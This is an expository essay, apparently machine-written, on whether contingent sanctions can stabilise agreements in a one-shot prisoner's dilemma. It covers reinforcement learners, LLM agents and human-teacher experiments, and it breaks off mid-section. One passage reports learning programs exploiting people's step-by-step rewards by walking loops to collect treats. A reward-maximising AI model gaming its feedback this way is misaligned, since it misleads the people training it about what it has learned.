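# How threatened punishment and promised praise can make an agreement stable in a one-shot game

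## What would make an agreement hold between agents who meet only once?

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Much of it deals with situations in which two parties would both gain by cooperating, but each would gain more if only the other cooperated. They can agree to cooperate, but whether they keep the agreement depends largely on what happens to someone who breaks it. In ordinary life, a court may award damages, the injured party may refuse to deal with that person again, and other people may hear of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry describes the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument for government, in which people hire a ruler to punish promise-breakers so severely that breaking a promise leaves them worse off than keeping it.

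Two agents that meet only once have no ruler over them and no future dealings to protect. They may still be able to talk before they act, and to punish or reward each other afterwards. If so, they can agree how each will act and announce in advance that an agent that breaks the agreement will be punished or publicly blamed, and that one that keeps it will be rewarded or publicly praised. Can such announcements make self-interested agents keep their agreement? Human strangers have always faced this question, and software agents dealing with each other for different owners now face it too.

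### The running example

Two agents, A and B, each choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B has the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 point each, although they could each have had 3 by cooperating.

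The *gain from defecting* is what an agent gets by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it, minus what it gets when both keep it. Here the gain is 5 − 3 = 2.

The example is a prisoner's dilemma, the most studied game in the field. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a version of it a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) entry, any payoffs will do if the lone defector does best, followed by two cooperators, two defectors and the lone cooperator. Some writers also require that the players gain nothing by taking turns exploiting each other instead of cooperating. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 meet this condition, because A and B would average 2.5 by taking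 turns, which is less than the 3 they each get by cooperating.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In this game, a policy is a choice of action. If both agents cooperate, either one gains 2 by switching to defection. If only one cooperates, that agent gains 1 by switching. If both defect, an agent that switches to cooperation loses 1. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and an agreement to cooperate is not one.

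All this assumes that the payoffs measure everything the agents care about. An agent so ashamed of breaking its word that it preferred the 3 to the 5 would not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Under the strict rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's game theory entry, adding shame changes the payoffs and therefore the game. This rule is fair, and it means that nobody can say how praise or blame will affect an agent without knowing how many points they are worth to that agent.

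### Why talking first is not enough

The prisoners would defect even if they could talk to each other first. In the popular version of the story, the police keep them in separate rooms so that they cannot agree to stay silent. Suppose instead that A and B can talk for as long as they like, and each promises to cooperate. If A believes B, A compares 5 with 3 and defects. If not, A compares 1 with 0 and still defects. The promises do not change the payoffs in the table. Game theorists call such talk *cheap talk*.

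Letting one agent go first, so that the other can see the promise kept, does not help either. If A moves first, B defects whatever A has done, because defecting earns B 5 rather than 3 if A cooperated, and 1 rather than 0 if A defected. A can foresee this, so A expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and defects too.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares devices meant to bring about cooperation. It leaves cheap talk out of its experiments because defection remains the dominant action. It also tests six language models, each told to maximise its own points, in the bare prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. The newer models defected nearly always, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. These agents, at least, behaved much as the table implies.

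Talk could still change what an agent does by changing the text the model reads, even if the payoffs stay the same. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same four payoffs and lets language-model agents exchange non-binding messages before they choose. But its pairs play ten rounds together, and an agent that breaks a promise in one round may suffer for it in the next, so those games are poor evidence about agents that meet only once.

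Talk is more clearly useful in games with more than one equilibrium. If two agents get 10 each by both choosing left, 1 each by both choosing right and nothing otherwise, each wants to match the other, and talking beforehand can settle whether they choose left or right. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection, so an agreement becomes useful only if something makes mutual cooperation a second equilibrium.

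### Adding a sanction stage

The candidate is a chance to respond. Extend the example to three stages:

1. **Agreement.** A and B agree that both will cooperate, and announce what each will do to the other if it defects and if it does not.
2. **Action.** Both cooperate or defect at the same moment, for the payoffs in the table.
3. **Sanction stage.** Each sees what the other did and may spend points against it. Every 1 spent takes 3 from the other.

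After that they part.

A *sanction* is anything done to an agent because of how it acted, whether punishment, reward, praise or blame. A *contingent sanction* is one that someone announced in advance and tied to a stated condition, such as "if you defect". A *verdict* is a public statement that someone kept or broke the agreement.

The last two stages resemble an experiment in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005), in which people in groups of three played a prisoner's dilemma once, anonymously, and could then pay to reduce each other's earnings. In one condition, each token a player spent took one token from the target. In another, it took 2.5 from a defector and 3⅓ from a cooperator. A rate of 3 is within the range that experimenters have used, though the players in this experiment made no agreement beforehand.

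Grose and Paternotte, in *Social Norms*, distinguish three ways to model punishment. A modeller can subtract something from the defector's payoff, make punishing a separate move in the game, or let the game repeat and count later defections as the punishment. They note that an advantage of the separate move is that it draws attention to what the punisher loses by punishing. Subtraction doesn't show that loss. It suits a *binding contract*, an agreement whose payments or penalties take effect automatically, whatever the parties want later. Repetition isn't possible for agents that meet only once.

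With a third stage, a policy has to cover more than one action. An *interaction policy* is a full plan for how the agent acts and how it responds to whatever the others do. One example is "cooperate; then spend 1 against the other if it defected, and otherwise spend nothing". Even if an agent can spend only 0 or 1, it has 32 such plans for the last two stages, because it chooses between two actions and then between two responses to each of the four possible outcomes (2 × 2⁴). Most of those responses are to outcomes that won't occur, but they matter because a threat is a response that the agent carries out only if the other defects, and nobody spends anything when both keep the agreement.

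If A cooperates and B defects, A has 0 and B has 5 before the sanction stage. Under the example plan, A then spends 1 to take 3 from B, which leaves A with −1 and B with 2. B would have had 3 by keeping the agreement, so it would cooperate if it expected this punishment.

But if A cares only about its own points, it won't spend the point to punish B. B has already defected, the two will never meet again, and spending the point would take A from 0 to −1. The threat can still be part of a Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no agent would gain by changing its plan while the others stick to theirs. If B cooperates, A never has to carry out the threat, so it would gain nothing by dropping it.

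Game theorists therefore use a stricter standard, the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. This is a Nash equilibrium in which every agent would want to carry out its plan in any situation that could arise, including those that won't arise if all goes well. With the payoffs above, a plan to spend 1 point on punishing B fails this standard. A threat or promise is *credible* if the agent would want to carry it out when the time came, or could not avoid doing so. A's threat would be credible if A valued seeing B punished at more than 1 point, or if a mechanism outside A's control spent the point for it.

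### Meeting once, and training on thousands of meetings

A *one-shot encounter* is a meeting between agents who will not meet again and whose later partners will not learn how they behaved. The agreement, action and sanction stages all belong to one encounter. The agents may already have experience with the game, which is easy to overlook when studying agents that learn.

A *reinforcement learner* is an agent that becomes more likely to repeat actions that were followed by reward and less likely to repeat those that were not. Developers train game-playing programs, robots and language models this way. Such a learner could play the example game without its sanction stage, against a different stranger each time. If a share p of the strangers cooperate, cooperating earns it 3p on average, and defecting earns it 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore earns 1 + p more, which is between 1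 and 2 points whatever the mix of strangers, so over thousands of meetings the learner drifts towards defecting.

Formal work on learning supports this, with one qualification. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse the donation game, which is similar to the example. Each agent can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Mutual defection is the only outcome in which each learner's action is the best reply to the other's. Yet learners that start with high enough expectations can settle into cooperating most of the time if the share of choices they make at random is below 1 − √(c/b), which is one half when the benefit is four times the cost. Defecting would still have earned these learners more, and Geng and colleagues attribute their cooperation to too little exploration and biased estimates of what each action is worth.

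Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, saw the same drift in a setting more favourable to cooperation. Their agents received a signal of how similar their two policies were, which gives the game cooperative equilibria. Policies that started at random and took turns learning the best reply to each other still generally ended in mutual defection.

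Experiments with people use the same arrangement. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes "stranger" treatments in which the experimenters anonymously reshuffled the groups every period, so participants played many times but each interaction was one-shot. People also learn across such meetings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's game theory entry, they tend to cooperate at first, as if the game were one round of a longer relationship, and to defect after some experience.

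A learner's experience in one training meeting can change how it treats the next stranger, but not how that stranger treats it, because the stranger knows nothing about the learner.

### Why repetition and reputation cannot do the work

Most explanations of cooperation among self-interested agents rely on the future. In the simplest, the same two agents keep meeting, and after each round there is a probability δ that they will play another. Let both follow a policy known as grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. An agent that keeps cooperating expects 3/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that defects at once gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

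3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

which comes to δ ≥ ½. If another meeting is at least as likely as not, the agreement can enforce itself. In a one-shot encounter δ is zero, and the condition reads 3 ≥ 5.

When Flood and Dresher showed John Nash their results, he pointed out that their players' frequent cooperation over a hundred rounds did not imply that defecting would be irrational in a single round. Language models respond to repetition too. On a scale where the average payoff is 0 if everyone defects and 100 if everyone cooperates, Tewolde and colleagues measured 7 when the games were played once with nothing added, and 59 when the same pair kept playing with δ at 0.8.

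Reputation can take the place of repeated play with the same partner, because an agent that defects against B today will meet C tomorrow, and C will know about the defection. Tewolde and colleagues note that this works only if agents can see enough of their partners' past and are likely to play again with someone. Geng and colleagues derive an exact condition for the donation game when people think well of anyone who cooperated in their last interaction and badly of anyone who defected. A policy of cooperating only with partners in good standing is stable among learners if γq > c/b, where γ is the weight they give to future rewards, q is the probability that an agent can see its partner's reputation, c is what the donor gives up and b is what the recipient gains. In a one-shot encounter q is zero, so the condition fails however much the agents value future rewards.

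## Why does reward or punishment after the fact fail between reinforcement learners who meet once?

A one-shot encounter has no repetition or reputation, but it still has a sanction stage. If B defects, A can spend 1 point to take 3 from B. B is a reinforcement learner, so the loss should make it a little less likely to defect again. In principle, a population of such learners could therefore train each other to cooperate without any agreement or announcement.

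Punishment after the fact fails for two separate reasons. It changes only what B does next time, when B will meet someone else, so A gives up reward to punish B and strangers get the benefit. A also gets nothing back for punishing, so it gradually learns to stop. If something kept every agent punishing, each would benefit from punishments that others had carried out, and strangers could cooperate. If A and B were going to meet again, A would stand to gain from punishing B, but it might still fail to learn this because the gain comes late.

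### What one punishment teaches

Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996), in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, used a very simple kind of reinforcement learner that can stand in for B. It keeps one number for each action, its estimate of what the action is worth. After each meeting it moves the number for the action it took part of the way towards the reward it got:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward

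They set the learning rate, α, at 0.1. Suppose B has so far met only cooperators who never punished, so it values defecting at 5 and cooperating at 3. When it defects against A, A punishes it. B's reward is 5 − 3 = 2, and its estimate for defecting falls from 5 to 4.7. B still prefers defecting by a wide margin, so it will probably defect against the next stranger too. If it does and that stranger doesn't punish it, the estimate rises to 4.73.

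B would come to prefer cooperation after eleven punishments in a row, since its estimate after k of them is 2 + 3 × 0.9ᵏ, which first drops below 3 at k = 11. Eleven different agents would each have to give up a point to punish B, and the benefit would go to B's later partners. If strangers punish with probability p, the estimate fluctuates around 5 − 3p. That is below 3 only when p is above 2/3, so whether B learns to cooperate depends on what most of the population does and hardly at all on A's own choice.

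Other learners may respond more strongly to a single punishment. Suppose that one punishment leads B to cooperate m more times, over all its later meetings, than it otherwise would have. Each of those times is worth 3 points to a cooperating partner, who gets 3 instead of 0. If n agents meet in random pairs, A is B's partner in one of every n − 1 of B's meetings, so A can expect to get back

3m / (n − 1)

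for the point it spent. The table takes a generous m of 10.

| Agents in the population | Points A gets back for each point spent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 |
| 5 | 7.5 |
| 31 | 1 |
| 101 | 0.3 |
| 1,001 | 0.03 |

A gains more than it loses by punishing B only if n is below 3m + 1, which is 31 here. In a one-shot encounter, A never meets B again, so it gains nothing from punishing B, however large m is.

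### How learning wears sanctions away

To work out what A learns about punishing, suppose A sanctions a defector with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), a logistic function of an adjustable number θ. A nearly always sanctions when θ is high and hardly ever does when θ is low. Each sanction reduces A's reward by c, and A has occasion to sanction in a fraction f of its encounters.

By the time A decides whether to sanction, the points from the action stage are already fixed. B's later conduct affects only strangers. The one part of A's expected reward that depends on θ is therefore the cost of sanctioning, −c f p. The logistic function has slope p(1 − p), so the gradient of A's reward with respect to θ is

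−c f p(1 − p).

A learner that follows its reward moves θ in the direction of this gradient. The gradient is negative whenever sanctions lower A's own reward, occasions for them arise and p lies between 0 and 1, because all the factors after the minus sign are then positive. A therefore never learns to sanction more. It learns by trial and error to sanction less, a conclusion that an agent could reach immediately by reasoning about its choice.

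Geng and colleagues prove more generally that a set of policies is stable under two standard kinds of reinforcement learning if every action they prescribe earns the agent taking it strictly more than any alternative would. In the running example, defecting and never sanctioning meets this condition, but cooperating and punishing defectors does not, because the punishing agent would earn more by keeping its point.

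To see how cooperation breaks down, suppose that every agent punishes defectors with probability p, whatever it did itself, and that a share x of agents cooperate. Cooperating earns 3x on average. Defecting earns 5x + (1 − x) − 3p. Cooperating is the better choice when

p > (1 + x)/3,

which is 2/3 when everyone cooperates. Once p slips below that, some agents start to defect. That lowers x, and with it the level of punishment at which cooperating is worthwhile, so cooperation declines gradually. If agents adjust their actions faster than they adjust their punishing, the share of cooperators settles at 3p − 1 while p falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

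| Chance of punishing a defector (p) | Share who cooperate (x) | Average points per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 or more | all | 3 |
| 1/2 | half | 1.25 |
| 1/3 | none | −0.33 |
| 0 | none | 1 |

Agents do worst when p has fallen to 1/3, because they all defect but still punish a third of the time, so they lose points to sanctions that no longer deter anyone. Since every partner now defects, A has occasion to punish in every encounter and unlearns punishing faster. The population ends at mutual defection without sanctions, with 1 point each.

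How long this takes depends mostly on f, the share of partners who defect. Learners occasionally try actions at random, so suppose that 5% of partners defect even when cooperating would earn them more reward. With c = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting p of 0.95, following the gradient lowers p to 2/3 in about 4,400 encounters. From a starting p of 0.99 it takes about 21,000, because the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero when an agent nearly always sanctions.

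Promised rewards fade much faster than threatened punishments. Suppose that A can give up 1 point to give 3 to a partner that cooperated. Cooperation again requires the probability of a reward, p, to be above 2/3, since 3 + 3p has to exceed 5. But A now gives up a point whenever it rewards cooperation, which is due in 95% of its encounters, whereas punishment for defection was due in only 5%. The probability of a reward therefore falls from 0.95 to 2/3 in about 230 encounters, a nineteenth of the time the same fall took for punishment.

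If nobody ever defected, f would be zero and so would the gradient. A would lose no reward by being willing to punish, and learning would neither weaken nor maintain that willingness. Chance changes in the policy could therefore lower p below 2/3 before anyone defected.

### Meeting the same learner again

A can gain from punishing B if they keep meeting, because A then benefits from B's better behaviour. The four experimental studies of learning agents described here and in the next part all let partners meet again, so none directly tests a one-shot encounter. However, they show what learners need before sanctions work.

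In one study, Brafman and Tennenholtz paired a teacher with a single student for up to 10,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 10 if both cooperated and −6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 13 and the other got −13. The teacher knew the game and tried to make the student cooperate as often as possible. One teaching method was tit-for-tat, in which the teacher copies the student's last action, so a student who defects gets a lower payoff in the next round.

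The results depended on whether the student could connect its action with the response one round later. A student that remembered the previous round and cared about later rewards cooperated almost 100% of the time, provided it experimented at random a fair amount. Tit-for-tat gave disappointing results with the simpler learner described above, which keeps one number for each action and has no memory. That learner credits each reward to the action it has just taken, so a punishment that arrives one round late counts against the wrong action.

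Brafman and Tennenholtz also derived a rough test of whether tit-for-tat will work on a student with a memory. It compares cooperating with defecting when the student is equally likely to do either, counting this round and, with weight γ, the next. With the payoffs of the running example the balance in favour of cooperating is

(3 + 0) − (5 + 1) + γ[(3 + 5) − (0 + 1)] = 7γ − 3.

The immediate part is −3. The teacher can encourage cooperation only through the part multiplied by γ, which is zero if the two never meet again. When Brafman and Tennenholtz tried many payoff tables and values of γ, students with a negative balance nearly always cooperated less than 20% of the time.

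In one result that doesn't fit neatly, two of the memoryless learners reached nearly 80% cooperation when they played each other without a teacher, as long as they experimented little. The most likely explanation is the lack of exploration that Geng and colleagues later analysed.

The teacher's own payoff played no part in these prisoner's dilemma experiments, so they don't show whether a self-interested agent would learn to teach. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) took up that question using rewards. It started from a difficulty that remains even when partners meet again. A standard reinforcement learner judges an action by the rewards that follow within one episode, meaning one complete play of the game. If A rewards B for helping, B's behaviour changes only after B has updated its policy, usually over many episodes. Within the current episode,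 A sees only its own loss from giving the reward.

Yang and colleagues illustrated this with a game called Escape Room. In the two-agent version, one agent has to pull a lever, which loses it 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. The best joint result is therefore 9. Ordinary learners either stayed where they were or both headed for the door, and their joint result was negative. When the same learners were given an extra "give reward" action, they solved the game in some runs and failed in others.

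Their own method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), separates the giving of rewards from the rest of the agent's policy. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and each gives the others whatever rewards its current incentive function prescribes.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its own payoffs plus the rewards it received.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
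4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own payoff in the new episode, minus a charge for the rewards it gave in the first.

In the last step the agent multiplies the effect of its rewards on the other's policy by the effect of that policy change on its own payoff. This is a form of *opponent shaping*, in which an agent deliberately influences how another one learns. In Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best joint result with two agents and with three, over 20 runs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LIO agents reached mutual cooperation, but an LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner rewarded the learner for cooperating and defected itself.

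The same learners stayed together throughout training, and LIO depends on that. If the recipient will never meet the giver again, the change in its policy has no effect on the giver's payoff, so the product of the two effects is zero. Only the penalty for giving rewards remains, and the fourth step drives the rewards towards zero, as the gradient above does.

In the Escape Room experiment, the agents that ended up pulling the lever stopped rewarding the agent that left by the door, since those rewards brought them no benefit. In a larger game called Cleanup, one agent cleaned a river while the other gathered apples and rewarded it for cleaning. For a long time the gatherer gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for attempts that missed the waste, but after about 40,000 episodes it was rewarding misses too. Yang and colleagues suggest that the cleaner had stopped missing, so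 the gatherer's incentive function no longer had examples of misses to keep it accurate.

### Agents built to sanction

The other remedy is to change what the sanctioner wants or does, so that it sanctions even when it gains nothing from the recipient's later behaviour. Suppose A receives a bounty r each time it punishes a defector. The gradient becomes (r − c) f p(1 − p), which is positive whenever the bounty exceeds the cost. A then learns to punish more often, whether or not it meets B again.

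Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) in effect tested this in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*. Each population had five agents using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. In each of 2,000 episodes, the agents played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with their partner. After each round, depending on the version, an agent could punish its own partner (direct punishment), someone from another pair (third-party punishment), or both. In some versions, agents could also choose partners by reputation. Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each version 20 times.

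In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment, an agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. If the target was a defector, the punisher got some points back. When it got back 7, for a net loss of 3, no population learned to punish and all ended in defection. When it got back 12, for a net gain of 2, all populations converged to cooperation.

In the losing version, punishment disappeared even though conditions were very favourable to it. Partners stayed together for ten rounds, and in a population of five they were likely to meet again soon. Everyone could see everyone else's reputation, and agents improved their own by punishing defectors. These advantages did not make up for a net loss of 3 points, even when agents chose partners by reputation. It is therefore hard to see how punishment could survive among strangers.

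The version in which punishment was profitable also had problems. With direct punishment, agents at first punished cooperators as well as defectors, so nobody had a reason to cooperate. From about the 140th episode they learned that punishment was profitable only against defectors, and cooperation rose sharply around the 350th. As defectors became scarce, agents had fewer chances to profit from punishing, so punishment fell to a low level, and when agents chose their partners, roughly a tenth of the population kept defecting. Third-party punishment brought more cooperation but also more punishment of cooperators, and the populations that used direct punishment earned the most overall.

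Dasgupta and Musolesi also varied the population from 5 to 30 agents, with partner selection, and saw similar behaviour at every size. This fits the bounty calculation. An agent that profits immediately doesn't need to meet the same learner again, so its return doesn't shrink as the population grows.

However, the target lost only 3 points while the punisher got 12, so most of the bounty came from outside the pair. The simulation also decided which punishments were just. Without outside funding or a judge, A in the running example could still gain 2 points overall by keeping the 3 it takes from B, but it would gain just as much from punishing a cooperator.

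Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, call it unrealistic to assume that punishers profit directly. Their agents lose points by punishing and get nothing back, but they keep doing it because a fixed formula, rather than reward learning, sets the chance that they punish. Each agent first trains a network to recognise which actions by another agent would hurt it most, and treats those as defections. The chance of punishing starts at 1 and falls as the share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce the other agent's defections rises. Worse defections bring heavier penalties. The agent learns the rest of its behaviour from its points, including those it loses by punishing and by being punished.

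A calculation for one of their games shows why this works. Five agents each decide whether to put 1 point into a common pool, which the game triples and divides equally. Contributing costs an agent 1 and returns 3/5, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. If each of the other four punishes non-contributors by an amount δ, learning favours contributing when

0.6 − 1 + 4δ > 0,

or δ > 0.1. The cost of punishing doesn't appear, because an agent pays it whether or not it contributes itself. In the gradient for p that cost was everything, but here no gradient acts on the decision to punish. In the simulations Tang and colleagues needed somewhat more than the calculation suggests. They got full cooperation with penalties of 0.3 or more at every cost they tried, up to 1.4, but with a penalty of 0.2 only when punishing cost 0.4 or less.

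They then tested four more complicated games, with five training runs for each method. In all four, the same agents interacted repeatedly. Most of the rival methods failed to learn to use punishment well when it was added as one more action to learn about. One rival added an artificial reward for punishing, regardless of which action was punished. In a game about collecting coins, its agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect the coins.

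Adapting the punishment contributed little to cooperation when all the agents used the method. When Tang and colleagues fixed the chance of punishing a defection at 1, the joint score in the coin game went from 24.63 to 24.62. When they replaced the trained network that recognises defections with an untrained one, the score fell to 0.01. Cooperation depended on agents reliably punishing the right actions. The adaptive formula was useful against opponents that always defected, because it stopped the agent from wasting points on punishing them.

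A designer can go further and hard-code the punishment. In their other study, Brafman and Tennenholtz imagined a designer who controls some of the agents in a shared environment and programs them to punish anyone who breaks its rules. These punishers learn of offences they did not suffer and go on punishing in later meetings, so this isn't a one-shot encounter either, but the idea can be applied to one. If a share s of the strangers in the running example always punish defectors and the rest never do, a defector facing a cooperator expects 5 − 3s, and cooperating is better once s is above 2/3. If spending 1 point took 10 from the target, s would only have to be above 1/5.

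Brafman and Tennenholtz intended their punishers for agents that already know about the punishment and can reason about it. Such agents never break the rules, so no punishment takes place. A reinforcement learner has to discover the punishment by defecting and losing points, and each new learner has to do the same.

### When the sanctioner is a person

People often reward and punish even when they expect nothing in return, so the gradient argument is less of a concern for them. But a reinforcement learner may not interpret a reward the way the person intended, which is a different problem.

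Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. After each step, people could respond with anything from a mild shock to a few treats. Most rewarded each step in the right direction. These rewards make sense as comments on each step, but a dog that wants as many treats as possible can exploit them. It walks towards the house collecting treats, returns through the garden, is scolded once or twice, and starts again. With feedback scored from −1 to +1 per step, one six-step loop of this kind earned the dog 1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of 39 people.

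Those people had judged single steps by different dogs. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight days, and on the last day the dog walked the loop in front of them. Some had begun to cut back on treats by then, but 24 of them still made the loop worth walking.

Both experiments used dogs with scripted movements. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues had 180 people train programs that actually learned. Some programs treated feedback as evidence about which action the teacher wanted, and people taught these the whole task. Others treated feedback as reward to maximise. These learned to stay on the path, but many walked back and forth collecting rewards instead of going into the house. Their teachers did not cut the rewards that caused this, and gave slightly more to the programs best able to exploit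 them. Simulated teachers that rewarded only arrival at the house, and punished wrong turns, could train every type of program, so the task was not too hard.

These meetings between one teacher and one learner went on for days of game time. A single meeting would give the person even less chance to notice and correct the misunderstanding. The difference between the two kinds of learner matters most after the teacher has gone. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences, and who goes on writing them long after the mentor has stopped reading his work. A learner that only maximised praise would stop when the praise did. Similarly, if B took A's punishment as evidence that defecting was wrong, and cared about that, it might cooperate with later strangers who never punish anyone. If B counts only points, its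 estimate of the value of defecting climbs back towards 5.

People seem to expect others to learn from the disapproval a punishment communicates. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that clearly communicates disapproval but takes nothing from the offender to work as well as one that imposes a loss. Under the learning rule used for B above, such a punishment would not change B's estimate for defecting unless B valued approval for its own sake.

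## How can a policy agreed at the start, with threatened sanctions, be a Nash equilibrium?

If A punishes B without warning, that can change only how B treats later strangers. But if A announces the punishment before either of them acts, B can take it into account in the same encounter, as long as it understands and believes the announcement. Whether the agreement then holds depends on what each agent could gain by breaking it while the other keeps it.

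### The policy in full

An agreement that both will cooperate leaves a good deal open. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, treat a contract as a constraint that some pairs of policies satisfy and others violate. "Both cooperate" rules out the 16 of each agent's 32 plans that begin with defecting. The other 16 differ in when the agent spends a point at the sanction stage, and many of them never punish a defector. A and B therefore need to agree on the responses as well:

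1. Cooperate.
2. At the sanction stage, spend 1 point to take 3 from the other agent if it defected. Otherwise spend nothing.

To check that this is a Nash equilibrium, suppose B follows the agreed policy and consider everything A could do. Both agents sanction simultaneously, so B's response can depend on whether A cooperated but not on what A does in the sanction stage.

- If A cooperates, it gets 3 and B takes nothing. A ends with 3 if it spends nothing, or 2 if it spends a point.
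- If A defects, it gets 5 and B takes 3. A ends with 2 if it spends nothing, or 1 if it spends a point.

None of A's 32 plans earns more than 3, and the agreed policy earns exactly 3. The same holds for B, so neither can gain by changing its plan alone.

In general, let g be the gain from defecting and s the amount that the punishment takes. Defecting changes an agent's payoff by g − s, so the agreement is an equilibrium when

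s ≥ g.

Here s is 3 and g is 2. A punishment of exactly 2 would be just enough, but it would leave A indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The proof doesn't depend on the agreed action being good, so sanctions can support bad agreements too.

The threatened response has to make the defector lose something. Sajja and colleagues describe a "conditional complier", which keeps a contract until it sees the other side break it and then does whatever is best for itself against an exploiter. Their contracts run over many weeks of payments and deliveries, so a supplier that cheats early can lose later payments. In a one-shot encounter, A has no later trade to withdraw, so if A were a conditional complier, it would just keep its point and B would keep all 5.

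Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, derives a stricter condition for penalties that take effect automatically. In Fligler's example, two suspects get 10 each if both stay silent and 6 each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one gets 11 and the other gets 1. A suspect gains 1 by confessing if the other stays silent, and 5 if the other confesses. A penalty of 2 for confessing would make mutual silence an equilibrium, but mutual confession would remain one too, since a suspect who expects the other to confess would get 4 by confessing and only 1 by staying silent. Fligler's suspects agree to a penalty of 6, which exceeds both gains, so each does best by staying silent whatever the other does. Fligler proves that, with any number of players, cooperation becomes the only equilibrium if each player's penalty exceeds the most that player could gain by defecting under any combination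 of the others' choices.

An automatic penalty of 3 would meet this stricter condition in the running example, where defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. But A and B have to carry out the punishment themselves, and they can plan not to. If both plan to defect and never sanction, each gets 1 and neither can do better by changing only its own plan, so this is still an equilibrium alongside the agreed policy.

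### Missed defections and several punishers

If A notices a defection only with probability q, the punishment takes q × s from a defector on average. The condition becomes

q × s ≥ g,

so in the running example A has to notice at least two defections in three. If each agent threatened to spend 2 points and take 6, noticing one in three would be enough.

It makes no difference to B whether A sometimes misses defections or sometimes ignores them on purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1980) worked out how likely a punishment has to be for a threat to succeed. In his example, the threatened party gets 0 by complying, 1 by defying the threat unpunished, and −X by defying it and being punished. It complies if the probability of punishment is above 1/(1 + X). This is the same rule, because defying gains 1 and the punishment takes away 1 + X.

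In a large population, q can stand for the chance of meeting an agent that punishes rule-breakers. In an example from Brafman and Tennenholtz, an agent that breaks a rule gains 8 when it meets an agent that only follows the rule, and loses 7 when it meets a punisher. On average, an agent loses by breaking the rule if q is above 8/15, or just over half.

Brafman and Tennenholtz also point out that two agreements with the same total payoff can need different amounts of punishment. In another of their games, each player gets 0 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. When both agree to cooperate, each could gain 10 by defecting. If they agree that one cooperates and the other defects, the total payoff is still 0, but only the cooperator is tempted to break the agreement, and it would gain only 5. Such an agreement could be fair on average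 for Brafman and Tennenholtz's agents, which meet many times in random roles. Two agents that meet once would have to settle who takes the loss.

Several punishers can share the work. If m agents have agreed to punish, each notices a defection with probability q and each takes s, the condition becomes

m × q × s ≥ g.

If defecting gains 2 points and four punishers each take 3 from a defector, each needs to notice only one defection in six. If they notice every defection, each needs to take only half a point. The penalty threshold of 0.1 in Tang and colleagues' five-player game comes from the same calculation, a gain of 0.4 divided among four punishers. Extra observers help less when only the first to notice can punish. The chance that at least one of the four notices must then reach 2/3, so each must notice about 24% of defections.

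If four punishers are each meant to take exactly half a point and one stays out, the defector loses only 1.5 points and comes out ahead. Two members of the group could also agree to defect together and not punish each other. A Nash equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that no agent can gain by changing its plan alone. Fligler uses a stronger standard, under which no group can gain by changing its plans together. Fligler shows that suitable automatic penalties, which defectors can't waive for each other, meet this standard in a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

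### Why a promised reward fails where a threat holds

The cost of punishing appears in none of these conditions. A could threaten to spend 100 points to take 3 from B, and the policy would still be a Nash equilibrium, because A never spends them if B cooperates. (Whether A would spend even 1 point after a defection is a separate matter, which the Nash standard doesn't test.)

The agreement can also use a promise instead of a threat. A and B agree to cooperate, and each promises that if the other cooperates, it will then give up 1 point to give the other 3. If both keep the whole agreement, each ends with 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 points, compared with 3 under the threat. The table gives A's payoff under each agreement when B keeps its side.

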